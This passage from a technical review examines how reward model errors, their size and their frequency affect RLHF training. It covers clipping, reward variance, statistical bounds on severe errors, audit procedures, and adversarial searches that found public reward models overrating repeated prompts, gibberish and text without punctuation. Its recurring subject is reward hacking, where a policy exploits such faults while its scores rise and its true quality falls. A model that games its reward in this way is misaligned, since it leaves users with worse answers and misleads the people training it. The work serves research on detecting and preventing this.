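Clipping probably failed because its limits moved with the policy. As the policy finds higher-scoring text, the running mean rises and the upper limit rises with it. The sigmoid instead compares scores with a fixed reference, the base policy's responses. In a separate test, a fixed ceiling on the scores also reduced the damage.

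High scores carried little information that could be lost in these experiments. Fu and colleagues found that the sigmoid reward tracked the judge's preferences up to about 0.8, which corresponds to a lead of only 1.4 points, and less closely above that.

The sigmoid helped less with GRPO, which already limits advantages, but that limit did not prevent the problem. When Fu and colleagues trained Llama3.1-8B with GRPO on unprocessed scores, the win rate fell from about 68% to 52% while the reward model's scores kept rising. With the sigmoid, it ended near 62%. Qwen3-4B-Base did slightly better without the sigmoid, at 84% against 81% with it. Limiting the advantage slows the effect of each error, but if the reward model consistently prefers a certain fault, the policy still moves toward that fault in every group.

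### Scores that vary too little

If large margins are dangerous, a developer might be tempted to shrink all of them. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, show why this is no remedy. They study reward variance, the variance of the scores that a reward model gives to the policy's own responses. It equals half the average squared difference between the scores of two random responses:

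$$\operatorname{Var}_{y\sim\pi}[r(y)] = \tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_{y,y'\sim\pi}\big[(r(y)-r(y'))^2\big].$$

When the variance of the scores under the policy is small, every likely response has an advantage near zero, so the policy gradient is almost zero too. Razin and colleagues prove that the time needed for a given improvement is at least proportional to the variance to the power $-1/3$. Dividing all scores by 10 cuts the variance by a factor of 100 and raises this minimum time about 4.6-fold. Standardizing the scores would undo this uniform change, but not one that squeezes together the scores of likely responses and leaves those of unlikely ones far apart.

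They also prove that training can be arbitrarily slow with a perfectly accurate reward model when it gives all likely responses nearly equal scores. Training can be fast even with a reward model that ranks almost every pair wrongly, provided it scores a single excellent response much higher than everything else.

The experiments trained Pythia-2.8B with RLOO, using ArmoRM as the true reward and putting all reward models on the same overall scale. One reward model kept ArmoRM's ranking but compressed the differences between its scores. The other five came from ordinary preference training.

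| Reward model | Accuracy on the policy's responses | Reward variance |
|---|---|---|
| Compressed true reward | 100% | 0.111 |
| True reward | 100% | 0.256 |
| Five trained models | 58.7–66.0% | 0.314–0.630 |

The compressed model raised true reward much more slowly than less accurate models did. In the first couple of epochs, optimizing one of the trained models even raised true reward more than optimizing the true reward itself. After one epoch, the increase in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's responses. The average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, 0.94. These correlations come from only a handful of reward models, one of which the researchers built to be accurate but slow to raise true reward. With longer training, true reward leveled off sooner under the trained models, and it could eventually fall.

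High variance at the start does not guarantee fast learning either. In the five-response example, the initial variance is 0.82 under the true reward, where training stalls, and 0.19 under the erroneous scores, where training reaches the best response. Under the true reward, the variance falls to about 0.0004 once the policy writes the mediocre response 99% of the time and the best one 1% of the time.

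Reward variance also does not distinguish correct rankings from errors. If the earlier test pairs for models A and B were random pairs of the policy's responses, model A's variance would be 4.05 and model B's 4.45. Model B's two 20-point errors account for the whole difference, so model B would look better for training if judged by variance alone. Razin and colleagues found a similar problem with RM-Gemma-2B, a public reward model. It had the highest variance for every policy they tested and produced the largest increase in its own scores, but because its accuracy was low, it did not produce the largest increase in true reward. A developer who wants to reduce severe errors without slowing training therefore needs to shrink the margins of wrongly ranked pairs while keeping the margins of correctly ranked pairs large.

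## How many comparisons, and from where, are needed to find severe errors?

The largest error in a test set is a weak guarantee, because a training run scores far more responses than a test does. If all pairs come from the same distribution, each is equally likely to contain the largest error. The chance that $N$ new pairs include a larger error than any in a test of $n$ pairs is therefore

$$\frac{N}{N+n}.$$

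Suppose a developer tests a reward model on RewardBench's 2,985 pairs and then uses it in a run that scores 480,000 responses, or 240,000 separate pairs. The chance that the run's largest error exceeds the test's largest is 98.8%, and on average about 80 of the new pairs would exceed the test's maximum. How far they exceed it depends on the tail of the error distribution. If the 433 margins of Afsharrad and colleagues' plain model came from an exponential distribution, the typical largest margin would grow from about 25 points to 42. With a power-law tail of $t^{-3}$, it would grow more than fourfold.

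### What a clean test rules out

Suppose an evaluator fixes a threshold for severe errors in advance and finds none in $n$ independent pairs. If the true share of severe errors is $p$, a clean test has probability $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the value of $p$ that makes this probability 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

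Statisticians call this the rule of three. For 3,000 pairs the bound is 0.1%, so the run above could still contain about 240 severe errors. Real runs vary widely in size. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (Huang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) sampled 51,200 responses for a dialogue task and a million for summarization, which would allow about 26 and 500 severe errors. To get the bound below one expected severe error, an evaluator needs three times as many pairs without a severe error as the run contains.

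The rule is common in drug safety, where a trial that finds no cases of a side effect doesn't prove that the drug never causes it. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that the rule also applies to subgroups. For example, RewardBench's safety section has only 740 pairs, so finding no severe errors there leaves an upper bound of 0.4% on their rate. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* adds that reviewers should ask how thoroughly a trial looked for harm. The same applies to preference labels, because if annotators notice only half of the severe errors, the bound doubles from $3/n$ to $6/n$.

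If the test contains $k$ severe errors, the upper bound is the value of $p$ at which the probability of finding $k$ or fewer is 5%. The table gives the results for 3,000 pairs.

| Severe errors found | Estimated rate | 95% upper bound | Upper bound on expected severe errors in 240,000 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.10% | 240 |
| 1 | 0.03% | 0.16% | 380 |
| 2 | 0.07% | 0.21% | 500 |
| 5 | 0.17% | 0.35% | 840 |
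| 10 | 0.33% | 0.57% | 1,360 |

Finding one severe error in a test instead of none raises the upper bound on the severe error rate by little more than half, so the two results differ less than they seem to.

### Resampling prompts instead of pairs

These formulas assume independent pairs, but pairs that share a prompt are not independent. Suppose an evaluator draws eight responses to each of 107 prompts and compares every pair within each prompt, for 28 pairs per prompt and 2,996 in total. One bad response with a hugely inflated score causes seven severe errors, one against each of the other responses to that prompt. The exceedance rate is 0.23%, but all seven errors come from a single response.

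The bootstrap, a method that estimates uncertainty by resampling the data, can account for this. The evaluator draws 107 prompts at random with replacement, keeps all the pairs of each drawn prompt, and recomputes the exceedance rate at every threshold. After a few thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the results at each threshold form its 95% interval. In this example, the interval runs from 0% to 0.70%. Resampling individual pairs would give 0.07% to 0.43%, which is too narrow and wrongly excludes rates near zero.

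The bootstrap fails when the test contains no severe errors, because every resample also contains none and the interval shrinks to zero. In that case, the evaluator should use the rule of three, with the number of prompts as $n$. With 107 prompts, up to 2.8% (3/107) of prompts could still produce severe errors. For a fixed number of pairs, one pair from each of many prompts is therefore much more informative than many pairs from a few prompts.

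### Saving labels

Labels usually cost far more than scores, and most pairs don't need one. An error can have a margin above $t$ only if the two scores differ by more than $t$. Writing $\Delta$ for the score difference, the exceedance rate is

$$E(t) = P(|\Delta| > t)\times P(\text{wrong order} \mid |\Delta| > t).$$

The evaluator can compute the first factor without labels and needs labels only for the second. Suppose 10% of pairs have a difference above the threshold. With a budget of 3,000 labels, the evaluator can score 30,000 pairs and label only the 3,000 with large differences. If the reward model ranks all of them correctly, the bound is 0.01% instead of 0.1%.

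### The policy moves away from the test

All these bounds hold only for pairs from the same source as the test, and training changes the source. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) shows this in a toy task where each response is a point on a plane. The reward model, a very small neural network trained on comparisons between points from the base policy, ranked such points accurately. Its accuracy on the policy's own points fell quickly as training moved the policy away from the base policy. True reward rose at first and then declined.

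More comparisons from the base policy would not necessarily help. A reward model that can't represent the true reward exactly has to make errors somewhere, and fitting it to the base policy's responses puts the errors where those responses are rare. Ackermann and colleagues therefore retrain the reward model on the same labeled pairs, but multiply each pair's loss by

$$w = \frac{\pi(y^+)\,\pi(y^-)}{\pi_0(y^+)\,\pi_0(y^-)},$$

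where $\pi$ is the current policy and $\pi_0$ the base policy. This is importance weighting: pairs that the current policy is more likely to write count for more. In the toy task, three rounds of training, with a reweighted reward model after each 200,000 samples, brought the policy close to the best possible one.

They also tested the method on language models, with a larger reward model as the true reward. For Pythia 1B on summarization, the win rate against reference summaries rose from 62.9% with ordinary training to 73.6% with three rounds. But the method also changes the KL penalty to measure distance from the previous round's policy instead of the base policy. In a test with one random seed, this change alone raised the win rate from 59.6% to 67.5%, and the full method reached 71.7%.

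It is unclear how much of the remaining gain comes from the weights. Raw weights vary enormously, so Ackermann and colleagues capped the ratio at about 10 and raised it to the power 0.001. Under their formula, no weight can then exceed 1.0023, and a pair that has become a million times less probable still has a weight of 0.986.

Their language model experiments measured the results of training but not the reward model's accuracy during training. Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026) measured that accuracy on the same summarization task in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. In ordinary training, accuracy on the policy's own responses fell toward 50% as KL divergence grew. They then reduced, and sometimes reversed, updates for responses whose advantage would change sign after a small change to the reward model's last layer. With this method, accuracy stayed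 around 60%, and the final win rate was 60% instead of 21%.

Accuracy can fall without severe errors becoming more common, because a trained policy's responses become more alike and pairs with small quality gaps are easier to misrank. Neither paper reports error margins, so we don't know whether severe errors became more common or only trivial ones did.

Reward quality doesn't always decline during training either. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) trained Qwen3-1.7B on tasks with known answers, using a judge's estimated probability that an answer was correct as the reward. Across 25,600 responses, the average reward stayed 0.04 to 0.06 below the true accuracy at every stage of training. This is good evidence against a general drift but weak evidence about rare errors, because even if 1% of the responses were wrong answers with a reward near 1, they would move the average by only 0.01.

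### Three sources of test pairs

| Source | What it can establish | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed benchmark | How reward models compare on the same pairs | Faults in text that the policy writes only after training |
| Samples from the policy at several stages | How common severe errors are at each stage | Errors too rare for the sample, and changes between stages |
| Search for bad responses with high scores | That severe errors exist, and what they look like | How common they are |

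A fixed benchmark is inexpensive and researchers can check its labels carefully, but its pairs may come from models that write quite differently from the policy. Some of the severe errors it finds may therefore hardly matter, since Shang and colleagues show that errors on very improbable responses barely affect training for a while. It can also miss errors that do matter. Razin and colleagues found that reward models with high accuracy on a public dataset but low accuracy on the policy's own responses tended to be less effective for training the policy.

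Sampling from the policy fixes this mismatch, and later samples can reveal errors that early ones miss. Suppose the base policy writes a badly overrated response once in 10,000 times. A sample of 3,000 pairs, or 6,000 responses, has only a 45% chance of containing it. If training makes the response 100 times as common, the same number of pairs will contain about 60 copies. A response generally becomes common faster when the reward model overrates it by a larger margin, so repeated small tests during training can catch a severe error that one large test before training would miss.

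Selection can also make errors more frequent without any training. If none of 6,000 base-policy responses is badly overrated, the upper bound on the rate of such errors is 0.05%. But best-of-100 can make any response up to 100 times as probable, so up to 5% of the responses it returns could be badly overrated.

### Searching for severe errors

Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, trained a language model to find responses that a target reward model overrates. They used a second reward model as a rough check on quality. If $r_1$ is the target's score, $r_2$ the second model's score and $T(x)$ the target's average score for ordinary responses to the prompt, the search policy receives

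$$\begin{cases} r_1(x,y) - \lambda\,r_2(x,y) & \text{if } r_1(x,y) > T(x),\\ \text{a lower reward} & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The search policy therefore has to keep the target's score above average while driving the second score down. Bukharin and colleagues put both scores on the same scale and set $\lambda$ between 8 and 12, so lowering the second score counts for much more than raising the target's score further. They then kept only responses on which the two reward models disagreed unusually strongly. In an ablation, the success rate fell from 93% to 16% when the reward weighted both scores equally, and to zero when the reward had no threshold.

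In a simulated setting, a search counted as successful if the target scored the response above average while a trusted scorer put it nearly two standard deviations or more below average. The search succeeded on all 128 test prompts. Training an ordinary policy on the target's score for three times the best number of steps succeeded on only 1.3%. The search therefore found severe errors that ordinary training rarely reached, at least in runs of that length.

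They also attacked three leading public reward models. The table shows how often human annotators and an AI judge, DeepSeek-R1, agreed that the response with the higher score was worse.

| Target | Human annotators | DeepSeek-R1 | What the target overrated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 100% | 99% | Responses that repeat the prompt |
| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward | 83% | 71% | Gibberish in the middle of long text |
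| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 79% | 76% | Text without punctuation |

Bukharin and colleagues then added about 1,000 of these errors to the training data, each paired with an ordinary response marked as better, and trained a new reward model. After two rounds of this, the search no longer succeeded. Policies trained on the new reward model kept improving for two to three times as many steps. Its RewardBench accuracy rose only from 83.3% to 84.0%, so a developer who looked at accuracy alone would have seen almost no benefit. The procedure used about three times as much computation as ordinary training.

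Failing to find severe errors does not prove that a reward model has none. Bukharin and colleagues acknowledge that their search misses faults that both reward models share. *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself* (2025) uses no second reward model. Instead, it trains a policy on reversed preferences, so that it tends to write bad responses, and uses the tested reward model's scores to steer the text toward the highest-scoring ones. This method depends on the policy's responses actually being bad.

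### Why a search can't measure frequency

A 100% success rate describes only the search policy's responses. It would be the same whether the policy that developers plan to train writes such text once in a thousand responses or once in a trillion. Adding the search's findings to an ordinary test set would therefore make the exceedance rates meaningless.

Importance weighting can turn a search into a frequency estimate if the evaluator knows how probable each response is under both policies. With $k$ responses from a search policy $q$, the estimated rate under the policy $\pi$ is

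$$\hat p = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \frac{\pi(y_i)}{q(y_i)}\,\mathbf{1}[y_i \text{ is badly overrated}].$$

If 80 of 100 search responses are badly overrated, and each is a million times less probable under $\pi$ than under $q$, the estimate is 0.8 in a million.

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, used this approach to estimate how often language models give harmful answers. A small sample can miss many of these answers. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of 313 harmful requests when sampled once per request, but gave at least one to 74% of them when sampled 10,000 times per request. To find these answers faster, the researchers altered the model's internal activations to make harmful text more likely, then reweighted the results. This method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than ordinary sampling and could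 estimate probabilities around one in 10,000 from 500 samples.

The method works only if the search policy can produce every kind of failure that the target policy can. A search policy that has converged on text without punctuation will almost never sample other faults, so its estimate will usually be too low. Angell and colleagues reduce this risk by mixing the altered model with the original or switching back to the original partway through a response. They did not apply the method to reward model errors. Doing so would also require a reliable way to label each response.

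*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) instead extrapolates from a small evaluation to a much larger deployment. This assumes that future prompts will resemble the tested ones, which is harder to defend when the policy is changing, because its responses to the same prompts change.

### An audit procedure

An evaluator can combine these methods in six steps.

1. Sample two responses from the current policy for each of many prompts, such as 30,000, taken from the prompts that training will use. Run a search as well, but keep its findings in a separate list.
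2. Normalize the score differences by the typical spread of the base policy's scores within a prompt. Use the same spread at every later stage, because the policy's own spread shrinks during training. Fix several thresholds before looking at any labels.
3. Label every pair whose score difference exceeds the lowest threshold, or a random sample of them if there are too many. Hide the scores from the annotators and ask how much better one response is, so that the labels also measure the quality gap. Label a few hundred of the remaining pairs to estimate the overall error rate.
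4. Plot the exceedance rate at each threshold, with intervals from resampling prompts. Where there are no errors, plot the upper bound from the rule of three instead of zero.
5. Have new annotators relabel the largest errors, mixed with correctly ranked pairs that have equally large leads. Correct the labels and redraw the curve.
6. Repeat the audit at several stages of training, with new samples from the policy each time. For five audits, replace $3/n$ with $4.6/n$, which gives 99% confidence in each bound and at least 95% in all five together. Between audits, track signals that need no new human labels. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) recommends following the distribution of scores, disagreement among verifiers, and responses with unusually high rewards but weak independent support.

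## Do severity measures predict training results better than accuracy does?

Auditing the size of errors takes much more work than running a benchmark, so it is worthwhile only if severity predicts something about training that accuracy does not. Researchers have tested accuracy as a predictor several times but have hardly tested severity. Even the link between accuracy and policy performance "remains poorly understood", according to the survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026).

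### Accuracy in a controlled setting

Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, trained ten reward models from the same Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters, reversing a different share of the training labels for each. Each of the ten then took a turn as the true reward, with the other nine as imperfect substitutes for it. The researchers optimized a Llama policy against every reward model, once with best-of-1,280 and once with PPO without a KL penalty. They measured the result as a share of the attainable gain,

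$$\frac{J(\pi) - J(\pi_0)}{J(\pi^*) - J(\pi_0)},$$

where $J$ is the expected true reward, $\pi_0$ the base policy, $\pi$ the policy optimized on the substitute, and $\pi^*$ the policy optimized in the same way on the true reward.

The rank correlation between RewardBench accuracy and this share was 0.75 for best-of-N and 0.61 for PPO. The most accurate substitute usually did not produce the best PPO policy, but on average it did about as well as the second-best of the nine.

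Wen and colleagues also worked out what accuracy would predict if errors were as simple as possible. Suppose each score is the true reward plus an independent error, and both are normally distributed. Let $d$ be the share of each point of score gained in optimization that is a real gain in true reward. They computed the relationship between $d$ and accuracy numerically, but it also has a short formula:

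$$d = \cos^2(180^\circ \times \text{Acc}).$$

Only 21% of the gain is real at 65% accuracy, compared with half at 75% and 90% at 90%. A severity measure would add nothing in this case, because the error rate already determines how large the errors are relative to differences in true reward. Severity can only help with other kinds of errors.

The real results departed from the curve. Quality hardly fell as best-of-N selection became stronger when one reward model served as the true reward, but with another it fell noticeably under nearly all the substitutes, including some of similar accuracy. This is overoptimization, where scores keep rising while true quality falls. Wen and colleagues suggest that something more complex than independent noise causes it, but they did not examine the sizes of the errors, so heavy tails are only one possible cause.

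### The nearest thing to a test of size

Another experiment compared measures computed from five responses per prompt. The table shows how well each predicted the share of the attainable gain.

| Measure | What it uses | Best-of-N | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pearson correlation with true reward | Sizes of scores | 0.663 | 0.685 |
| Spearman correlation with true reward | Ranks | 0.664 | 0.680 |
| Accuracy over all pairs | Order | 0.656 | 0.671 |
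| Accuracy with two responses per prompt | Order | 0.635 | 0.642 |
| Calibration error | Confidence | 0.173 | 0.063 |

Using the sizes of the scores made almost no difference in predicting training results, even though the Pearson correlation responds to how severe an error is. For example, if five responses have true rewards of 1 to 5 and the reward model scores all of them correctly except the worst, the Pearson correlation is 0.21 when the worst response scores 5.1 and −0.61 when it scores 22. The Spearman correlation, which uses only ranks, is 0 in both cases.

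But this is a poor test of rare, large errors. The researchers averaged the correlation over RewardBench's 2,733 distinct prompts. Each prompt's correlation lies between -1 and 1, so a severe error on one prompt changes the average by less than 0.001, whatever its margin. The reward models probably made few such errors anyway, because they differed only in how many labels were reversed and their training included a term to keep scores small.

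The figures are also less precise than they look. A later experiment with the same reward models, again without a KL penalty, gives a rank correlation of 0.48 for PPO, not 0.61, and the paper does not explain the difference. Gaps of 0.01 between measures are therefore meaningless. In the same experiment, the correlation is 0.67 with a KL coefficient of 0.05, so the penalty may make training more predictable, but the gain is not much larger than the unexplained difference.

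### Better test pairs, with no measure of size

Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization*, measured overoptimization directly. They used mathematics problems, where the true reward is whether the answer is correct, and 14 public reward models. For each one they ran best-of-N with up to 1,024 samples and fitted two curves to the results: $f$ for true reward and $g$ for the reward model's scores, both as functions of the strength of optimization $x$. Their measure is the area between the curves relative to the area under the first:

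$$\gamma = \frac{\int_0^k |f(x)-g(x)|\,dx}{\int_0^k f(x)\,dx}.$$

A value of 0 means scores and true reward rise together. This is closer to a severity measure than accuracy is, because it depends on how far the scores of selected responses are from their true quality. Like an error margin, it requires scores and true reward to be on the same scale.

$\gamma$ also predicted PPO results well, with a straight-line fit explaining more than 70% of their variation ($r^2 > 0.7$, or a correlation of at least 0.84). It matched best-of-N results closely too, but partly because it is calculated from best-of-N on some of the same problems. Measuring $\gamma$ takes more than 500,000 responses per reward model, so Kim and colleagues looked for a test that would track it but needed less computation. They tried 16 designs, and the table shows how much of the variation in $\gamma$ some of them explained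 for one of the two policies.

| Correct responses | Incorrect responses | $r^2$ with $\gamma$ |
|---|---|---|
| One, by a human | One, by a GPT-4 without RLHF | 0.032 |
| One, by GPT-4o | One, by a GPT-4 without RLHF | 0.179 |
| One, by GPT-4o | One, by a randomly chosen model | 0.820 |
| One, by GPT-4o | Three styles of one GPT-4o response | 0.214 |
| One, by GPT-4o | Three, by randomly chosen models | 0.915 |
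| Three, by randomly chosen models | Three, by randomly chosen models | 0.943 |

The top row shows the design of RewardBench's mathematics section, where human solutions average 219 tokens and machine-written ones average 407. A reward model can therefore tell them apart by length without checking the mathematics. From such comparisons, Kim and colleagues conclude that a test should minimize differences other than correctness, compare several responses per problem, and take them from many models.

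All 16 designs count only right and wrong orderings, without measuring margins. Accuracy went from nearly useless to highly predictive of training results because the pairs changed.

The design that tracks $\gamma$ best does not necessarily predict training results best. One design explained about 90% of the variation in $\gamma$ and 74% of the variation in PPO results, while another explained over 83% of the variation in PPO results. These figures come from at most ten PPO runs per policy, so some of the best design's lead over the other 15 is probably due to chance.

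### A strong predictor for best-of-N, a weak one for PPO

RewardBench 2 includes the largest test of how well a benchmark predicts best-of-N results. Malik and colleagues used each of 113 reward models to pick the best of 16 responses on seven sets of tasks, including mathematics, coding and factual questions. The models' average results had a correlation of 0.87 with their benchmark scores. The Ties section, the only one whose scoring uses the size of score differences, was among the weaker predictors. The researchers attribute this to the tasks not requiring the skill that Ties tests.

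They then trained one policy, Tulu 3 8B SFT, with PPO on 17 reward models. Before this training, the policy averaged 54.1 on nine tasks.

| Reward models | Benchmark score | Best-of-16 | After PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine decent ones built on Tulu models | 49.8–68.7 | 48.0–53.8 | 59.5–60.7 |
| Three deliberately poor ones built on Tulu | 6.1–42.0 | 20.8–49.8 | 38.0–56.4 |
| Two built on Tulu but trained on different prompts | 65.6–66.7 | 49.2–50.0 | 57.0–58.5 |
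| Three built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 69.4–72.9 | 54.7–56.4 | 54.5–56.4 |

The reward model with the highest benchmark score also did best in best-of-16 sampling, but training on it raised the policy's average by only 0.4 points. Training on one that scored 23 points lower raised it by 6.1 points. The two reward models differed mainly in lineage. The less accurate one came from the same Tulu model as the policy, while the more accurate one came from a different descendant of Llama 3.1. Lowering the KL coefficient did not remove the gap. Malik and colleagues also found that reward models slightly favor text from their own base model, but they did not test whether this preference explains the gap.

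The correlation between benchmark score and PPO result is 0.72 across all 17 runs, but only 0.21 without the worst reward model. The benchmark can identify a very poor reward model, but the nine decent ones had PPO results within 1.2 points of each other, so there was almost no difference to predict.

### When a judge is right for the wrong reasons

Some reward models write out their reasoning and then name the better of two responses. *R-Align* (Lai, Huang et al., 2026) compared two of these judges, RRM-32B and Qwen3-14B, whose accuracy differed by at most 0.6 percentage points on each of three benchmarks. The researchers then used each judge to train the same Qwen3-8B policy. Rewards rose steadily in both runs, but the policy trained with RRM-32B collapsed while the one trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving.

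The judges also differed in how often their reasons were sound. Lai and colleagues had another model, Gemini 3 Pro, check whether the reasoning behind each correct verdict identified the decisive difference between the responses. In one example, a user's presentation has gone badly, and a judge correctly picks the kind reply, but only because it has bullet points. A policy trained with such a judge can learn to write bullet points instead of kind replies. On HelpSteer3, 59.0% of RRM-32B's correct verdicts failed this check, compared with 40.0% of Qwen3-14B's.

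The paper defines a fidelity score, the share of all pairs on which both the verdict and the reasons are right. On the three benchmarks, fidelity had a correlation of 0.92 to 0.96 with policy quality, compared with 0.22 to 0.38 for accuracy. Most of this gap seems to come from one judge, RRM-32B. For the six other judges, the published scores give correlations of 0.81 to 0.92 for fidelity and 0.65 to 0.81 for accuracy. Among these six, lower fidelity also went with a slightly better policy in one case. Training Qwen3-14B to give correct verdicts, whatever its reasons, lowered its fidelity on HelpSteer3 from 44.5% to 40.1%, but the policy then trained with it scored 59.4, compared with 59.1 before.

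Changing how a judge is trained gives more convincing evidence. Lai and colleagues rewarded judges only when both the verdict and the reasons were right, and the resulting policies averaged 59.7 and 61.7 for the two sizes of judge. When only the verdict counted, the policies averaged 57.6 and 59.4.

This finding is not about error margins, because all mistaken verdicts had scores of the same size. The policy received +1 if the judge preferred its response to a reference response and −1 otherwise. The collapse with RRM-32B shows that training can fail badly without extreme scores. Differences in quality between responses may have contributed, since a judge that relies on formatting can prefer a tidy answer that is dangerously wrong, but the researchers did not measure how bad the preferred responses were. Their measure assesses why a judge is right, which helps predict whether it will still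 be right about the text a policy learns to write.

### The experiment nobody seems to have run

Two searches of the preprint server arXiv found no study testing whether the distribution of error margins predicts training results. Such work may exist elsewhere, such as inside AI companies. Afsharrad and colleagues measured the margins but did not train a policy. *Towards Understanding the Influence of Reward Margin on Preference Model Performance* (2024) reports that the margin required when training a reward model affects the resulting policy, which is a different question. The experiment that raised scores to the power of 8 comes closer, but it also changed the margins of correct pairs.

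*PoEM* (2026) gives indirect evidence that the sizes of scores matter. It predicts the policy that a new reward model, the target, would produce by combining policies already trained on other reward models. On 325 of 347 prompts, a prediction based on five smaller reward models from the target's family was closer to the real policy than a second training run was. A weighted sum of those five models' scores explained 87% of the variation in the target's scores within each prompt. For nine reward models from other groups, the figure was 55%, and their policies gave a worse prediction. But this measures agreement between reward models, which may share the same severe errors.

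A direct test would need reward models that have the same error rate but whose largest errors differ in size. One way to build them is to make a reward model overscore responses with a recognizable fault, such as repeating the prompt. Suppose a trusted scorer supplies the true reward, the reward model being tested scores ordinary responses to each prompt between −1 and 1, and about one response in 1,000 has the fault. One version of the reward model gives faulty responses a score of 5, and another gives them 20. Both versions score ordinary responses identically and rank every faulty response above them, so the versions differ only in the margin between faulty and ordinary responses.

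Best-of-N is a useful check because it should return faulty responses equally often under both versions. Training with a KL penalty should give different results. With a penalty coefficient of 2, the optimal policy would produce the fault in about 1% of its responses under the first version and 95% under the second. If the algorithm is GRPO with groups of eight, the only faulty response in a group gets nearly the maximum advantage of 2.65 under both versions, so early training should differ much less. The researchers would use the same starting policy and prompts for both versions, run several random seeds, and track true reward, KL divergence and how often the fault appears throughout training. They should also vary how much the fault lowers true reward, to separate the effect of the margin from the effect of the quality gap.

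An experiment with a planted fault would show that the margin can matter, but not how often it does in practice. Finding out how often would require a second experiment with ordinary reward models, trained with different losses, data and seeds. The researchers would group the models by error rate, put their margins on a common scale, and test whether the exceedance rates predict the change in true reward within each group. Since the trusted scorer can label any number of pairs, they could test each model on hundreds of thousands of the policy's responses and find errors that a benchmark would miss. About 29 reward models would give an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.5, but showing that severity predicts the change better than accuracy does would take considerably more models.

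### Why is the prediction weak?

Poor test pairs are the best-supported explanation, at least in mathematics, where changing the pairs made a large difference. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) also reports that its test, built around individual users' preferences, predicts best-of-N and PPO results significantly better than other benchmarks. It is less clear which pairs are best. Razin and colleagues warn that accuracy may mislead when the benchmark's responses differ from the policy's. But when Wen and colleagues replaced RewardBench's responses with samples from the model they were optimizing, the correlation fell from 0.75 to 0.64 for best-of-N and rose only from 0.61 to 0.65 for PPO.

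The quality of the responses mattered more in these experiments. The most predictive pairs for PPO compared a high-ranking response with a middling one, while those for best-of-N compared a middling response with a poor one. This is probably because PPO pushed the policy further, so its results depended more on how well the reward model ranked good responses.

The evidence that researchers have been using the wrong measure of severity is much weaker. The Pearson correlation predicted training results only slightly better than accuracy did, and harm-aware accuracy was also a weak predictor. Neither result provides much evidence about tails, because the Pearson correlation could not have detected a rare, large error and harm-aware accuracy ignores how large an error is.

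Shang and colleagues argue that how well a reward model works depends heavily on the policy and the algorithm it is used with. In the RewardBench 2 experiments, one reward model was the best of 17 for best-of-N and nearly useless for PPO. A single number for each reward model cannot predict both outcomes, whether that number reflects how frequent its errors are or how large. An exceedance rate from a fixed benchmark would therefore have the same weakness as accuracy from that benchmark. If severity does predict training results, this is most likely to show when severity is measured on the responses of the policy in question, with scores processed as the training algorithm will process them.
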